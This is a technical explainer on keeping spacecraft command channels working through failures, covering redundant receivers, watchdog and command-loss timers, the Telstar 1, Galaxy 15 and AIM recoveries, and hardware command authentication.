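Before turning on B, operators disable the reconfiguration module, which might mistake B's silence during start-up for a failure and switch back to A. ECSS forbids local automatic changes to a unit suspected of having failed, but notes that a system-level response such as a reboot can still bring such a unit back into use. The next pulse turns B on, and the hardware telemetry shows its power status. Another pulse moves the relay that gives B control of the data bus. A last pulse turns A off so that it can't interfere if it is still partly working.

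B's ordinary telemetry begins and continues past 40 seconds. B needs some record of what the spacecraft was doing, and ECSS expects missions to keep this in permanent storage so that operations can continue safely after a switchover. Operators can then use ordinary commands to mark A as failed and re-enable the reconfiguration module. Near Earth, the recovery could take a few minutes of contact. At Saturn, where Cassini's signals took about three hours for the round trip, the three resets and the switchover would take at least 12 hours if operators waited to see each result.

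If B also crashes after 40 seconds, more resets are unlikely to help, because both computers are probably crashing for the same reason. Operators then need a program that doesn't use the faulty software or data. ECSS requires access to every stored software image whichever processor is in use, and it suggests starting the spare processor in a maintenance mode for this purpose. It also requires the spacecraft to survive the complete loss of its saved operating data, which implies a mode that works without that data. Direct commands can power up and reset the processor. Once it is running a basic program, operators can send the correction by ordinary command.

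## What keeps the command channel open when other parts fail?

The switch from computer A to computer B depends on every part between the ground and the relay: an antenna, a receiver, a decoder, the circuit that drives the pulse, and the power for all of them. If one of these parts fails along with the computer, the pulse never reaches the relay. Designers therefore duplicate these parts, keep both copies running where they can, and add timers that start a search for a working combination when no command gets through.

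### Antennas

A spacecraft that has lost its orientation should receive commands through a low-gain antenna, which collects less signal than a dish but works over a much wider range of directions. NASA's Voyager 1 and 2, which left Earth in 1977 for the outer planets, each carry both kinds. Ludwig and Taylor's *Voyager Telecommunications* gives the gain in the radio band that carries commands as about 36 decibels for the 3.66-metre dish and about 7 for the low-gain antenna. This 29-decibel difference means that the dish collects roughly 800 times as much signal when it points at Earth.

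The small antenna stops working once the spacecraft is too far from Earth. The Voyagers used theirs as an emergency antenna until the 1980s, when the signal became too weak. Both spacecraft have depended on the dish since then. In 2023 operators mistakenly sent Voyager 2 a command that turned its dish two degrees away from Earth. Digital Trends' *NASA accidentally loses contact with legendary Voyager 2* reported that the spacecraft could then neither receive commands nor send data back to Earth.

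Cassini had two low-gain antennas as well as a dish. Operators can partly make up for a weak signal by sending more slowly, because each bit then carries more energy. According to Morgan, Cassini's command rate after it entered safe mode was 7.8125 bits per second. At that rate, the 400-bit transmission calculated earlier for a single pulse command would take 51 seconds. In 2003 engineers made Cassini switch automatically to the dish one hour after entering safe mode, which raised the rate to 250 bits per second.

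The command channel also depends on the ground antenna. Voyager 2 is so far south of the plane of the planets that only the Canberra station has a line of sight to it. The Voyagers' commands need a 70-metre antenna, according to Ludwig and Taylor, and Canberra has one. Spare equipment on Voyager 2 cannot make up for the loss of that antenna.

### Receivers and decoders

A spare receiver that is switched off is of little use to the ground, because the command to switch it on would have to arrive through the failed receiver. The ECSS rules avoid this problem by requiring that two receivers stay active and that no command can permanently end reception, but not every spacecraft has that protection. Morgan gives the example of an operator accidentally turning off a receiver, which could cut off communication.

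Each Voyager carries two receivers and two command detectors (the units that extract the command bits from the radio signal), but only one of each has power at a time. Ludwig and Taylor list 4.3 watts for a receiver and 5.4 for a command detector, so running the second pair as well would take about 10 more watts. According to NASA, the Voyagers' nuclear power source now loses about 4 watts a year, so 10 watts equals about two and a half years of decline. Keeping the second pair off saves that power, but it means only an automatic routine on board can switch to the spare receiver after the first one fails.

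NEAR's two processors both decoded commands throughout the flight, and each received signals from both sides of the radio system. Scott, Artis and colleagues (1998) call this arrangement "actively redundant" in *The NEAR Command and Data Handling System*. Control bits in the message header kept the processors from carrying out the same command twice.

Connecting every receiver to every decoder is called cross-strapping. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two receivers and two decoders has a 2% chance of failing during the mission, independently. If receiver 1 feeds only decoder 1 and receiver 2 feeds only decoder 2, each pair has a 3.96% chance of failing, and the chance of losing both pairs is about 0.16%. With cross-strapping, the channel fails only if both receivers or both decoders fail, and the chance of that is about 0.08%.

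However, the extra wires can carry a fault from one side to the other. A power converter that fails with too high an output could damage both processors through their shared connections, so NEAR's engineers put overvoltage protection on those connections. ECSS, by contrast, normally has each pulse unit connect only to its own decoder for the last step of a hardware-decoded command.

### Pulse drivers and power

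NEAR's power switching unit could carry out 64 on/off relay commands. Either of two circuit boards could drive the relay coils, and each board took its instructions from one of the two processors. The boards decoded an eight-bit word with simple logic chips, without running a program, and drove the coils with individual transistors. If a relay jams, however, neither board can switch it, so a spare unit needs its own relay as well as its own driver.

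NEAR handled commands partly in hardware and partly in software. Circuits found and buffered the incoming frames, but software on the processor checked the commands and passed relay commands to the switching unit. The second processor was therefore little help against a software error, and the project had decided that nobody could change that software by command after launch.

NEAR's battery powered the relay coils and the circuits that decoded relay commands. A separate low-voltage supply powered the circuits that reported the relays' positions. If that supply failed, operators would lose the position reports but could still move the relays.

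The main protection for the receivers and decoders is the order in which a spacecraft sheds its loads. Voyager, like Cassini, sheds loads automatically when the voltage falls. If the computer's own supply voltage falls too low for the processor to work reliably, Voyager's routine also treats everything else on board as having reset and turns the essential functions back on.

Operators also turn off equipment over the years to save power. NASA has turned off science instruments on both Voyagers as their power declined. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, said that without these shutdowns the spacecraft would probably have had only a few more months before the end of the mission.

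### One cause, two failures

The calculation for cross-strapping assumed independent failures. A common-cause failure is one event or defect that disables several units at once. Two receivers are vulnerable to this because, like spare computers, they share a design and a dose of radiation, and perhaps also a batch of components or a power supply.

Suppose again that each receiver has a 2% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04%. Now suppose that one in ten of a receiver's failures comes from a cause that strikes both. The probability of losing both is then approximately

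*P* = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²,

where *p* is the probability that one receiver fails and *β* is the share of failures with a common cause. The first term is the chance of the shared event, and the second is the chance that both receivers fail separately. With *p* = 0.02 and *β* = 0.1, this gives 0.002 + 0.018² = 0.0023, or about 0.23%, which is nearly six times the independent figure. These inputs are illustrative and do not come from any spacecraft's record.

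| Share of failures with a common cause | Two receivers: chance of losing both | Three receivers: chance of losing all |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| 5% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.20% |

If the failures are independent, a third receiver cuts the risk of losing every receiver by a factor of 50. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause that disables every receiver, the third one cuts the risk only from 0.23% to 0.20%. Halving the share of common-cause failures reduces the risk more, and designers can lower that share by giving the receivers separate power supplies, separate locations or different designs. However, a second design needs its own development and testing and may have defects of its own.

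Cassini had a common-cause problem in its propulsion system. About a month after launch, the main regulator, which controls the pressure in the fuel tanks, leaked about 1,000 times faster than the worst case seen in tests. Morgan attributes the leak to a particle stuck in the regulator, probably debris from the firing of an explosive valve. The backup regulator could trap debris too, so engineers saw little point in switching to it unless the leak grew much worse. Instead, they opened an upstream valve just before each engine firing that needed pressure and closed it afterwards.

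In April 1978, less than a year after launch, one of Voyager 2's two receivers failed completely, and a capacitor shorted in the circuit that the other uses to lock on to the ground's frequency. According to *Voyager mission telecommunication firsts*, the second receiver could then lock on only within a frequency range narrower than its own drift with temperature. Operators still kept its full command function, although Ludwig and Taylor note that it needs special procedures. The two faults were different, so they do not establish a common cause, but they left Voyager 2 with only one damaged receiver before it reached its first planet.

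### Timers that act when no command arrives

Each of NEAR's processors had four hardware timers, which responded to very different kinds of missing signals. Any of them could force a hard reset, which reloaded the software and the default protection rules from permanent storage and reset all the hardware.

| Time-out | What it covered |
|---|---|
| 10.6 milliseconds | The processor is stuck waiting, for example for a response from memory |
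| 1.001 seconds | The software has not completed its one-second cycle |
| 4.0 seconds | The data bus has not started up properly |
| 12 days | No command has arrived from the ground |

The first three are watchdogs. The last is a command-loss timer, which covers cases where the software runs on schedule but commands do not get through. Scott and colleagues call it the "last resort timer". NEAR was in contact with the ground at least several times a week, so twelve days of silence meant that several contacts in a row had failed or not taken place.

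NEAR had a software timer that restarted with each valid command. If the timer ran out, a stored sequence of commands switched the uplink equipment to the spare side. Operators could set the timer's period from one hour to 12 days. With a setting shorter than 12 days, the spacecraft would try the spare uplink equipment before the hardware timer reset the processor.

Voyager has a longer procedure because its spare receiving parts are switched off, and it must search for a combination that works. *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition* (1997) describes the settings at the time. The timer that starts the search ran for four weeks until the winter of 1995–96, when operators extended it to six. If the timer expires, a routine switches through combinations of the spare hardware until a valid command arrives. That command stops the routine, restarts the timer and leaves the successful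 combination in place. The routine runs at most four times.

Cassini's version started with mild measures and moved on to drastic ones:

1. After several days without a command, the software selected a backup oscillator, put the spacecraft in safe mode and pointed the dish at the Sun. Seen from Saturn, Earth is never more than about six degrees from the Sun, which is much easier to find.
2. The software then waited 15 hours, to give the ground time to get a command through before any equipment changed over.
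3. It swapped the radio units group by group and waited five to seven hours after each change. That is about two round trips for a signal between Earth and Saturn.
4. After about 5 days and 20 hours, it switched to the spare computer, where the whole series started again.

Cassini's procedure repeated until a command arrived. The timers on Cassini and Voyager are both software, so they stop if the computer running them stops. They need a hardware watchdog to restart that computer.

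### What to leave to the timer and what to the ground

A timer can still act when the radio link has failed, but only by carrying out a response prepared in advance. With a ground command, people can respond to a problem nobody foresaw, but they need a working link and enough time. A hardware-decoded command is less flexible than an ordinary one because its pulse lines are fixed before launch, though people still choose which pulse to send and when.

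Morgan argues that onboard protection should handle a fault only if ground controllers cannot practically respond, or cannot respond in time. If a valve stuck open while Cassini was pressurising its tanks, for example, the pressure could become dangerous before the first sign of trouble reached Earth. In every case, ground controllers remain responsible for diagnosing the fault and returning the spacecraft to normal operation.

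The preset rules are hard to write. NEAR had room for 165 of them, and a rule could start a sequence that disabled some rules and enabled others. Engineers loaded new software on the processors 22 times before launch. Eight loads included a minor code change, and the other 14 only updated the rules and stored command sequences.

On Voyager, a serious computer error normally makes the software stop its activities, enter a quiet state and wait for instructions. If the spacecraft has already determined that it can no longer receive commands, the software restarts those activities automatically after the error, because waiting would achieve nothing.

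### When a timer fires wrongly

A command-loss timer measures only the time since the last valid command, so it runs out whether the receiver has broken, the ground antenna is under repair or the operators have forgotten to send anything. If the spacecraft is healthy, the response to a timeout interrupts its work and may replace a good receiver with a bad one. On a spacecraft in Voyager 2's condition, with only one working receiver, switching away from it would block all commands until the routine switched back.

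The Voyager team sends a command every week just to restart the timer. With a six-week setting, five weekly commands in a row would have to fail before the timer ran out. If each had an independent 5% chance of failing (again an illustrative figure), the probability of all five failing would be about 3 in 10 million. These failures, too, may share a cause. By late 2012, two ground stations were out of service for several months at the same time. This outage and competition from another mission cut tracking of each Voyager to between two and six hours a day. If the outage had included every antenna able to send commands, all the weekly commands would have failed.

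A longer wait lowers the risk of a false alarm but leaves a spacecraft that really cannot receive commands without help for longer. Six weeks is tolerable for a Voyager cruising through empty space but far too long for a spacecraft that is losing battery charge or whose propellant is about to freeze. Cassini's 15-hour wait is a compromise, since a false alarm at first caused only an interruption, and a single valid command would end the procedure before it affected the radio units.

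Other automatic protections can also reduce contact. In October 2024, a command to turn on a heater led Voyager 1 to enter a power-saving protective state. Space.com's *Voyager 1 spacecraft phones home with transmitter that hasn't been used* reports that the spacecraft turned off its main transmitter and switched to one that uses less power and had been idle since 1981. The team noticed the problem on 18 October, two days after sending the command, when the expected response did not arrive.

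### What "always works" can mean

No command works after every possible failure, so a claim that a command "always works" should list the failures it covers. For example, the claim might be that operators can reset either computer and choose which one is in control after the failure of both computers' software, the data bus, one receiver, one decoder or one pulse driver. It should also state its conditions, such as minimum supply voltage, minimum signal strength and temperature range. Engineers can then check the wiring against each listed failure and test it by disabling the part, sending the command and watching the relay.

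Testing 20 commands under each of ten listed failures takes 200 tests. The ten failures also form 45 pairs, so testing the commands under every pair would add 900 more. This is one reason designers usually promise only that no single failure will close the channel.

If 200 comparable tests all succeed, they show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Most of the assurance therefore has to come from showing that the command's path avoids the failed part entirely. Tests can still reveal a dependence that is missing from the drawings. NEAR's engineers tested each unit hot, cold, in vacuum and under vibration. They also built equipment that could drive every input of the command processor and monitor every output, and used it to send deliberately bad commands and confirm that the processor rejected them.

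The list also depends on which failures engineers consider possible. Scott and colleagues claim that NEAR's command and data system has "no credible single point of failure", where "credible" excludes failures that the engineers judged too unlikely. JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran Cassini and the Voyagers, uses waivers to exempt such failures from its single-failure rule. Cassini's leaking regulator was one of the waived failures.

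Some failures will still close the command channel. A total loss of power stops the receivers and decoders, which need electricity even though they run without software. Morgan notes that even the safe-mode response cannot run in a system-wide power loss.

A tumbling spacecraft may have power and working electronics but be able to receive commands only in short intervals. Suppose it turns once a minute and its antenna faces Earth for a third of each turn. A pulse command sent at 1,000 bits per second easily fits in that 20-second interval, but at 10 bits per second it takes 40 seconds, which is too long. A slow rate helps when the signal is weak, but it won't work here unless a second antenna covers the rest of the turn.

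If both receivers have failed for good, neither a timer nor a command can help, so Voyager carries a stored programme called the Backup Mission Load. It takes over after the fourth unsuccessful run, when the software permanently disables the search. With the six-week setting, the programme's last step comes almost 30 weeks after the last command arrived. The programme cancels calibration manoeuvres that might later need corrections from Earth and turns off the platform that carries the cameras. It keeps the remaining instruments collecting data and the dish following Earth, using pointing instructions that operators stored in 1990 to last until 2020 on Voyager 1 and 2017 on Voyager 2.

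## What do real recoveries and failed recoveries show?

Telstar 1, Galaxy 15 and AIM each stopped accepting ordinary commands while most of the satellite still worked. The fault was in the decoders on Telstar 1, the command-processing unit on Galaxy 15, and the receiver on AIM. None of these cases involved a pulse restarting a frozen computer, which is the standard use of a hardware-decoded command. The published cases are mostly unusual ones, because operators who recover a spacecraft within minutes by sending such a pulse have little reason to write a paper about it.

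### Telstar 1: radiation damage in the decoders

Telstar 1, an experimental communications satellite from Bell Telephone Laboratories, went into orbit on 10 July 1962. Its command path contained no software. *Command and Telemetry Systems* (Chapman, Critchlow and Mann, 1963) describes two receivers, two decoders and two switching units, which normally had power at all times. The decoders were logic circuits made mostly of transistors and diodes. Either side could normally move the satellite's nine latching relays.

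A Telstar command consisted of a start pulse and six bits, always three ones and three zeros. That allows 20 codes, and Telstar used 15 of them. The ground sent a tone for about 6.6 milliseconds to signal a one and about 3.3 milliseconds to signal a zero. For each bit, one of two transistor circuits, the "one gate" or the "zero gate", passed a pulse to a counter. After six counts, the decoder read out the stored code and sent a pulse towards the matching relay.

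*The Command System Malfunction of the Telstar Satellite* (Mayo, Mann and colleagues, 1963) reports that the satellite's second decoder failed to carry out a test command on 7 August and appeared to have failed completely by 21 October, leaving only the first decoder. On 18 November the satellite took eight minutes to respond to a command that it would normally have carried out at once. The delays grew during the week, and by 24 November neither decoder worked.

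Mayo and colleagues concluded that radiation had damaged the surfaces of certain transistors. The satellite received about 100 times the radiation its designers had expected, mostly from high-energy electrons. A high-altitude nuclear explosion on 9 July, the day before launch, had probably produced many of those electrons. The engineers estimated that ordinary component failure had only about a 1% chance of disabling each decoder within four months, but the same radiation affected both decoders.

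The receivers, relays, power supply and telemetry still worked, partly because the operators had prepared for the failure. As the command system deteriorated, they left the telemetry on and the communications equipment off. That equipment used more power than the solar cells could supply. If it had run down the battery, a protective circuit would have disconnected the battery and turned off nearly everything except the command system, and only a command could have reversed this. The telemetry let engineers see that normal signals were entering both decoders.

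Engineers first tried to restore the damaged transistors by sending commands. A damaged transistor often recovers when the voltage across it drops, which happens when a command switches it on. The engineers tested this by exposing two decoders to strong radiation in the laboratory. The one that received commands continuously worked up to 2.3 megarads and failed immediately after the commands stopped. The other, which received commands only occasionally, failed at 0.62 megarads. On the satellite, however, long strings of commands had no effect, even from a station in Johannesburg that could reach the satellite where the radiation was weaker.

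Engineers next tried to work around the broken part. They identified the six transistors most likely to have failed and designed altered commands for five of them. Each command would produce the right result even if the corresponding transistor had failed. Two of these commands failed on 19 December, and a third succeeded the next day.

The third command was designed for a zero gate that had become too weak to advance the counter. The ground replaced each zero with a one that had a short gap cut into it. The one gate switched on for long enough to advance the counter but too briefly to store a one, so the decoder recorded a zero. Because the timing margin was only about 30 microseconds, the ground equipment varied the gap width at random and repeated the command so that some attempts would have the right timing. Each attempt took only about a tenth of a second.

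This first success came 26 days after the complete failure. Both decoders then gradually improved, and by 3 January 1963, 40 days after the failure, they accepted normal commands again. Two accidents may have helped. On 27 December and 1 January, the satellite misread a command as the one that disconnects the battery. This left the decoders on solar power alone, so they lost power whenever the satellite passed through the Earth's shadow. After five such passes, the first decoder worked normally, so engineers deliberately left the battery disconnected the following night. Mayo and colleagues do not credit any single cause, because by 1 January the radiation had also fallen to less than a fifth of its mid-November level.

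The zero gate in the second decoder failed again on 5 February, and the first decoder worked normally only until 14 February. On 21 February the satellite apparently misread an altered command and disconnected its battery again, and it did not respond to any later command. According to Scientific American, the damage was irreparable. In the laboratory, the same misreading occurred when leakage reached a critical level in the "reset gate" transistor, the only one of the six for which the engineers had found no satisfactory altered command.

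On board, both the failure and the recovery took place entirely in hardware. The engineers could not send new code to the decoder, so they changed the radio signal instead. This required detailed knowledge of the circuit, decoders on the ground for testing, and telemetry from the satellite. Even then, the method could only work around particular faults, and radiation kept causing new ones.

### Galaxy 15: a reset that took 262 days

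Galaxy 15, an Intelsat satellite that relayed television from geostationary orbit, stopped accepting commands on 5 April 2010. The fault was in the baseband equipment, the electronics that handle commands after the receiver has removed the radio carrier.

In January 2011 Intelsat blamed the Galaxy 15 failure on a discharge of static electricity. *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie* (Clark, 2011) reports that investigators had ruled out a solar flare and narrowed the cause to two possibilities, both effects of the discharge on software. Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* attributes the fault to firmware in the telemetry and command subsystems. Engineers use "firmware" for both small stored programs and the wiring patterns of programmable chips, so it is unclear from these accounts whether a program or a chip's logic had locked up.

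Nearly everything else worked. The satellite kept itself pointed at the Earth and its solar panels at the Sun, and its transponders (the units that receive, amplify and rebroadcast signals) stayed on. According to Clark, telemetry stopped in April, but Tobias Nassif, Intelsat's vice president for satellite operations and engineering, told SpaceNews in December that his teams could still use it to assess the satellite's health.

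Without commands, Galaxy 15 could not hold its position and began to drift east past other satellites. Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands without success. On 3 May, according to SpaceNews, it tried a stronger series of signals to make the power system malfunction and force the transponders off, but this also failed.

Intelsat then had to wait for the satellite to lose power. Galaxy 15 controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which turn a satellite one way by spinning faster the other way. Outside forces slowly build up spin in the wheels, and removing it required a manoeuvre commanded from the ground. Intelsat first predicted that the wheels would reach their limit in late August or early September, then revised the prediction to between 28 November and 29 December, according to Hall (2011), in *AMOS Galaxy 15 Satellite Observations and Analysis*.

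The wheels reached their limit on 17 December. The satellite lost its lock on the Earth, its batteries ran down and the transponders shut off. But it regained its pointing for about 12 hours of each day, which probably recharged the batteries a little. On 22 December Nassif still expected a complete shutdown to take weeks. It came the next day, and the command unit reset "as it was designed to do", in the words of Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update*. The satellite soon accepted commands again, 262 days after the failure. (Clark dates the reset to 17 December, which is when the transponders shut down.)

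As with LightSail, no command is known to have caused the restart. Loss of power reset the unit, and Nassif said that only a full discharge would force the electronics to reset. If Galaxy 15 had any hardware-decoded commands, they evidently could not bypass the baseband equipment. A direct line to that unit's power switch might have ended the problem in April, if the line's decoder had been separate from the equipment that locked up.

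The satellite's working power and pointing systems also prolonged the failure by keeping the faulty unit switched on. A hardware timer like NEAR's, which forced a reset after 12 days without a command, would probably have fixed the fault within two weeks, since a reset fixed it in December. Instead, Galaxy 15 made 15 flybys of other satellites, and operators had to reroute signals to avoid interference. On 6 December it briefly interrupted a feed of weather satellite data to the US National Weather Service, according to Secure World Foundation (2011).

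Intelsat and the manufacturer, Orbital Sciences, then designed three software patches. According to *Software Glitch Blamed for Turning Satellite Into Space Zombie*, their two main purposes were to keep the satellite responsive to commands after a similar discharge and to shut off the transponders after 21 days without specific commands from the ground. The shutoff is a command-loss timer that limits the harm to neighbouring satellites. Intelsat sent the patches to its other satellites of the same type in October 2010, while Galaxy 15 was still adrift.

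Despite these measures, Galaxy 15 lost its command and telemetry links again on 10 August 2022, according to an Intelsat filing quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022). Via Satellite's *Intelsat Loses Command of Galaxy 15 Satellite* (2022) reports that Intelsat and the manufacturer concluded that space weather had probably locked up both baseband units. The transponders again kept working. SpaceNews reported that Intelsat was moving its customers to another satellite and would keep trying to regain command so that it could eventually retire Galaxy 15 from its orbit.

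### AIM: commands by signal strength

AIM was a small NASA satellite, launched on 25 April 2007, that studied noctilucent clouds (thin ice clouds at very high altitude). *AIM Long-Term Operations* (Ruswick, Welch and Ryan, 2025) describes how the Laboratory for Atmospheric and Space Physics at the University of Colorado operated it for almost 16 years with a faulty receiver.

The ground normally sends AIM's commands on a subcarrier, a tone within the radio signal that carries the bits. Nine days after launch, the receiver began to have trouble locking on to it. Without that lock, the receiver put out no bits, so neither hardware nor software had anything to decode. The outages lasted from hours to days at first, but from July 2012 to March 2017 the receiver went 1,684 days without locking. It began to work again after AIM's orbit took the satellite into continuous sunlight, and operators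 learned that temperature affected it. It worked again during a second sunlit period in 2018, but never afterwards. The team never found the cause.

The receiver could still register signal strength, and the onboard computer, transmitter and instruments all worked. The operators automated the satellite's observations, pointing and downloads so that it could run for long periods without commands. They also wrote flight software that read commands from changes in signal strength, a method they called Morse Code.

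The software averaged the signal over each 20-second interval and compared the result with the previous interval's average. It recorded a 1 if the signal had risen and a 0 if it had fallen. If there was little or no change, as with a slow drift, it repeated the previous bit. To send 1, 1, 0, 1, for example, the ground raised its signal, held it there for the second interval, lowered it for the third and raised it again for the fourth.

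Each Morse Code command was a 16-bit pattern that took 5 minutes and 20 seconds to send. This rate, 0.05 bits per second, was about 156 times slower than Cassini's slow safe-mode rate. The team chose 16 bits to avoid starting an operation by accident. Even so, a signal that varied at random all the time would have produced a given pattern about once every 15 days, so AIM's operators required several patterns in a fixed order.

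To run one of the 37 sequences stored on board, they went through these steps:

1. An "initialise" pattern told the software to expect a selection.
2. A "select" pattern chose a sequence. Three sequences were always available: recovery from a computer reset, exit from safe mode, and return of the pointing system to normal. The other 34 took turns, and the software changed the available ones every three hours.
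3. An "execute" pattern started the sequence. If it did not arrive within 48 hours, the software cancelled the selection.
4. A "stop and reset" pattern could interrupt the sequence, and the operators had to send it before starting another.

The operators could also build a new sequence in a part of memory they called the scratchpad. Each 16-bit word took 41 bits to send: 16 to announce the word, nine for its position and 16 for the data. Sending those bits took 13 minutes and 40 seconds, so operators normally loaded one word per contact. A sequence could have up to 300 words, which would take more than 68 hours to transmit. Because contacts were limited, a typical load took two to four weeks and a full one up to three months. Copying the finished sequence and starting it took about two more days.

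Operators reached AIM through NASA's relay satellites and needed contacts that were long enough and had a good line of sight. A poor view could leave the signal too unsteady for AIM to read, even when the ground was still receiving its telemetry. If AIM was turning to point elsewhere, the changing signal could flip bits, so operators avoided those times. They used telemetry to check every word in the scratchpad and resend any that were wrong.

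The method made a large difference to recoveries. The first time AIM entered safe mode, before Morse Code was in place, it took 39 days to recover, including a 12-day wait for the receiver to lock. It entered safe mode four more times, and with Morse Code the team recovered from these events in 3.5 days. (Ruswick and colleagues do not make clear whether that is the time for each event or for all four.)

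For nearly five years, Morse code was the only way to command AIM. During that time, the team spent almost two years preparing for the first period of continuous sunlight. Many of AIM's automatic actions started when it entered or left the Earth's shadow, so they would have stopped working in continuous sunlight. One instrument's new sequences took more than six months to load. To save time on smaller changes, operators learned to overwrite a single value in memory instead of reloading the whole table.

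They also needed a way to undo mistakes, because a second load to correct a bad setting could have taken weeks. Whenever they changed a risky setting, they included a command in the same sequence to restore the old value more than 18 hours later. If the change worked, they sent "stop and reset" before the delay ran out. Otherwise, the sequence would restore the old value without any further command, even if they had lost contact.

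Morse Code was too slow for AIM's failing battery. In the satellite's last years, the charging settings had to be changed within days. The team kept part of the scratchpad ready for these changes but eventually could not keep up. So many battery cells failed that the battery could no longer power the computer in the Earth's shadow, and without the computer the operators could not use Morse Code. They monitored the satellite for many weeks in case the receiver locked again, but it never did. They made their last attempt in the summer of 2023.

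Running software was therefore essential, because the receiver measured the signal but a program calculated the averages, recognised the patterns and started the sequences. One of the three always-available sequences recovered AIM from a computer reset, which implies that the pattern reader could survive a restart. A loss of power would disable it and also wipe critical automatic functions from the computer's memory.

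On AIM, the receiver failed while the software still worked, which is the reverse of the problem that hardware-decoded commands address. A pulse unit would not have helped, because its instructions also arrive as bits. A fixed circuit could in principle read signal strength and drive a reset line, since averaging and comparing are simple operations, but it would have had to be on board at launch. The team could write its program after the receiver had failed, and must have loaded it during the early periods when the receiver still locked occasionally.

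### Comparing the cases

The recovery of AO-40, an amateur radio satellite, comes closer to the standard use of a reset command. The satellite stopped transmitting on 13 December 2000, and on 25 December ground controllers reset its main computer and got it transmitting again, according to ARRL's *AO-40 Recovery Continues* (2001). The success of the reset doesn't show whether the command went through a hardware decoder or a program that was still running.

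| Case | What failed | What still worked | What the ground sent | Time to regain command | Result | Hardware or software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telstar 1, November 1962 | Both decoders | Receivers, relays, power, telemetry | Commands with altered pulses | 26 days to the first command, 40 to normal operation | Worked for seven weeks | All hardware |
| Telstar 1, February 1963 | The decoders again, and a misread command disconnected the battery | Unknown, as telemetry had stopped | Further commands | Never | Lost | All hardware |
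| AO-40, 2000 | Not settled | Enough to carry out a reset | A reset of the main computer | 12 days | Transmitted again | Not settled |
| AIM, 2007–2023 | The receiver's lock on the command bits | Signal measurement, computer, transmitter | Patterns of strong and normal signal | Minutes per pattern, weeks for a new sequence | Worked until the computer lost power | A hardware measurement that software read |
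| Galaxy 15, 2010 | Baseband command unit | Power, pointing, transponders | At least 150,000 commands, then a stronger signal | 262 days | Returned to normal | Software or firmware fault, and a loss of power reset the unit |
| Galaxy 15, 2022 | Probably both baseband units | Pointing, transponders | Attempts to regain command | No recovery reported that August | Intelsat planned to retire it | Not settled |

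Losing power restored Galaxy 15 and may have helped Telstar 1's transistors recover, but it ended AIM's mission. Galaxy 15 recovered because its command unit could start again without help from the ground. AIM's replacement command channel depended on a computer that the battery could no longer keep running, and on functions that a power loss would erase. A power switch is therefore a good target for a hardware-decoded command only if the equipment it controls can start from permanent storage and the supply can keep it running.

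Two of these losses look like common-cause failures. Telstar's second decoder failed about a month after the first, and Intelsat attributes its 2022 loss to one event that locked up both baseband units. Two cases are too few to say how often this happens.

Telemetry was as important as the command route in the two recoveries that engineers worked out for themselves. Telstar 1's engineers used it to determine that the fault lay beyond the receivers, and AIM's used it to confirm each word as it arrived. Both teams also had time. Telstar's engineers spent weeks on experiments while the satellite kept running on its own, and AIM's automation let it operate for days or months without a command. Neither method would have saved a spacecraft with only a few hours of battery left.

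These cases don't give a success rate for hardware-decoded commands, because successes and failures may not be published equally often. Suppose, for illustration, that operators send 1,000 reset pulses and 990 of them work. If one in a hundred of the successes leads to a publication and half of the failures do, the literature will contain about ten successes and five failures. A reader would then see a failure rate of one in three when the real rate was one in a hundred. Failures may also be underreported, since a commercial operator may prefer not to publish one that customers never noticed. A useful estimate would need operators' complete logs, showing every reset they sent, the fault they were trying to clear, and whether the pulse worked the first time.

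## How is the channel kept from strangers and from mistakes?

Flight software can refuse a command that arrives at the wrong moment or would leave the spacecraft without a working computer. A hardware-decoded command bypasses the software, so it also bypasses those checks. Anyone who can deliver a correctly formed packet to the pulse unit can therefore reset the computers or turn them off. Checksums don't prevent this, because they only detect noise and a stranger can calculate them as easily as the owner.

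According to NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022), incidents on the command links of civil missions have shown that safe operation could suffer. In NASA's experiments with spacecraft at the end of their missions, those without encryption or authentication were particularly susceptible. But requiring encryption or authentication on this channel is also dangerous, because operators need the channel most when something else has already gone wrong.

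### Checking the sender in hardware

Command authentication relies on a secret key that the ground and the spacecraft share. The ground calculates a short signature from the command and the key, then sends the command and signature together. The spacecraft repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the two signatures differ.

The MA28140, the decoder chip with a built-in pulse unit, does this in circuits of its own. Its datasheet, *MA28140 Packet Telecommand Decoder* (2001), describes these steps:

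1. The ground adds nine octets to the command: a 30-bit count, two bits that select one of three onboard counters, and a 40-bit signature.
2. On board, a shift register compresses the command, the count and 24 zeros into 60 bits. Part of the key sets how the register feeds its own bits back in.
3. The rest of the key is a list of 60 secret numbers, each 48 bits long. Each of the 60 bits from the register includes or leaves out one of them. The chip adds up the included numbers and keeps the last 48 bits of the total.
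4. The chip drops eight of those bits and compares the other 40 with the signature.
5. If the signatures match, the chip compares the count with its own counter. If these match too, it passes the command on and adds one to the counter.

A toy version of steps 3 and 4 uses four secret numbers, 9, 14, 3 and 12, and keeps the lowest four bits of the total. If the register holds 1011, the chip adds 9, 3 and 12, the numbers in the same positions as the 1s, to get 24, which is 11000 in binary. It keeps 1000, then drops the last bit to leave the signature 100. In the real chip, about a million different register values share each signature on average, so a stranger who sees a signature cannot tell which value produced it.

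These steps need only registers, adders and comparators, so they can run between the frame checks and the pulse unit without a program. When the chip's own authentication unit is on, it checks every command to access point 0, which leads to the pulse unit. ESA's *PTCD*, a circuit design modelled on the chip, includes the same authentication layer. If the main computer handled authentication or decryption instead, a frozen program would block the pulse meant to restart the computer.

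The nine extra octets lengthen the earlier example of a single pulse command from 400 bits to 464, so at 10 bits per second it takes 46 seconds instead of 40. Sending one command with every possible signature would take more than 200 years at 50,000 bits per second, the chip's top rate with authentication on. A flaw in the mathematics could make forgery much quicker than such blind guessing. The 40-bit signature is also short by today's standards. In June 2026, NASA Goddard Space Flight Center's *Bulk Security Standard for Spacecraft Communication* (2026) raised its requirement from 64 bits to 128.

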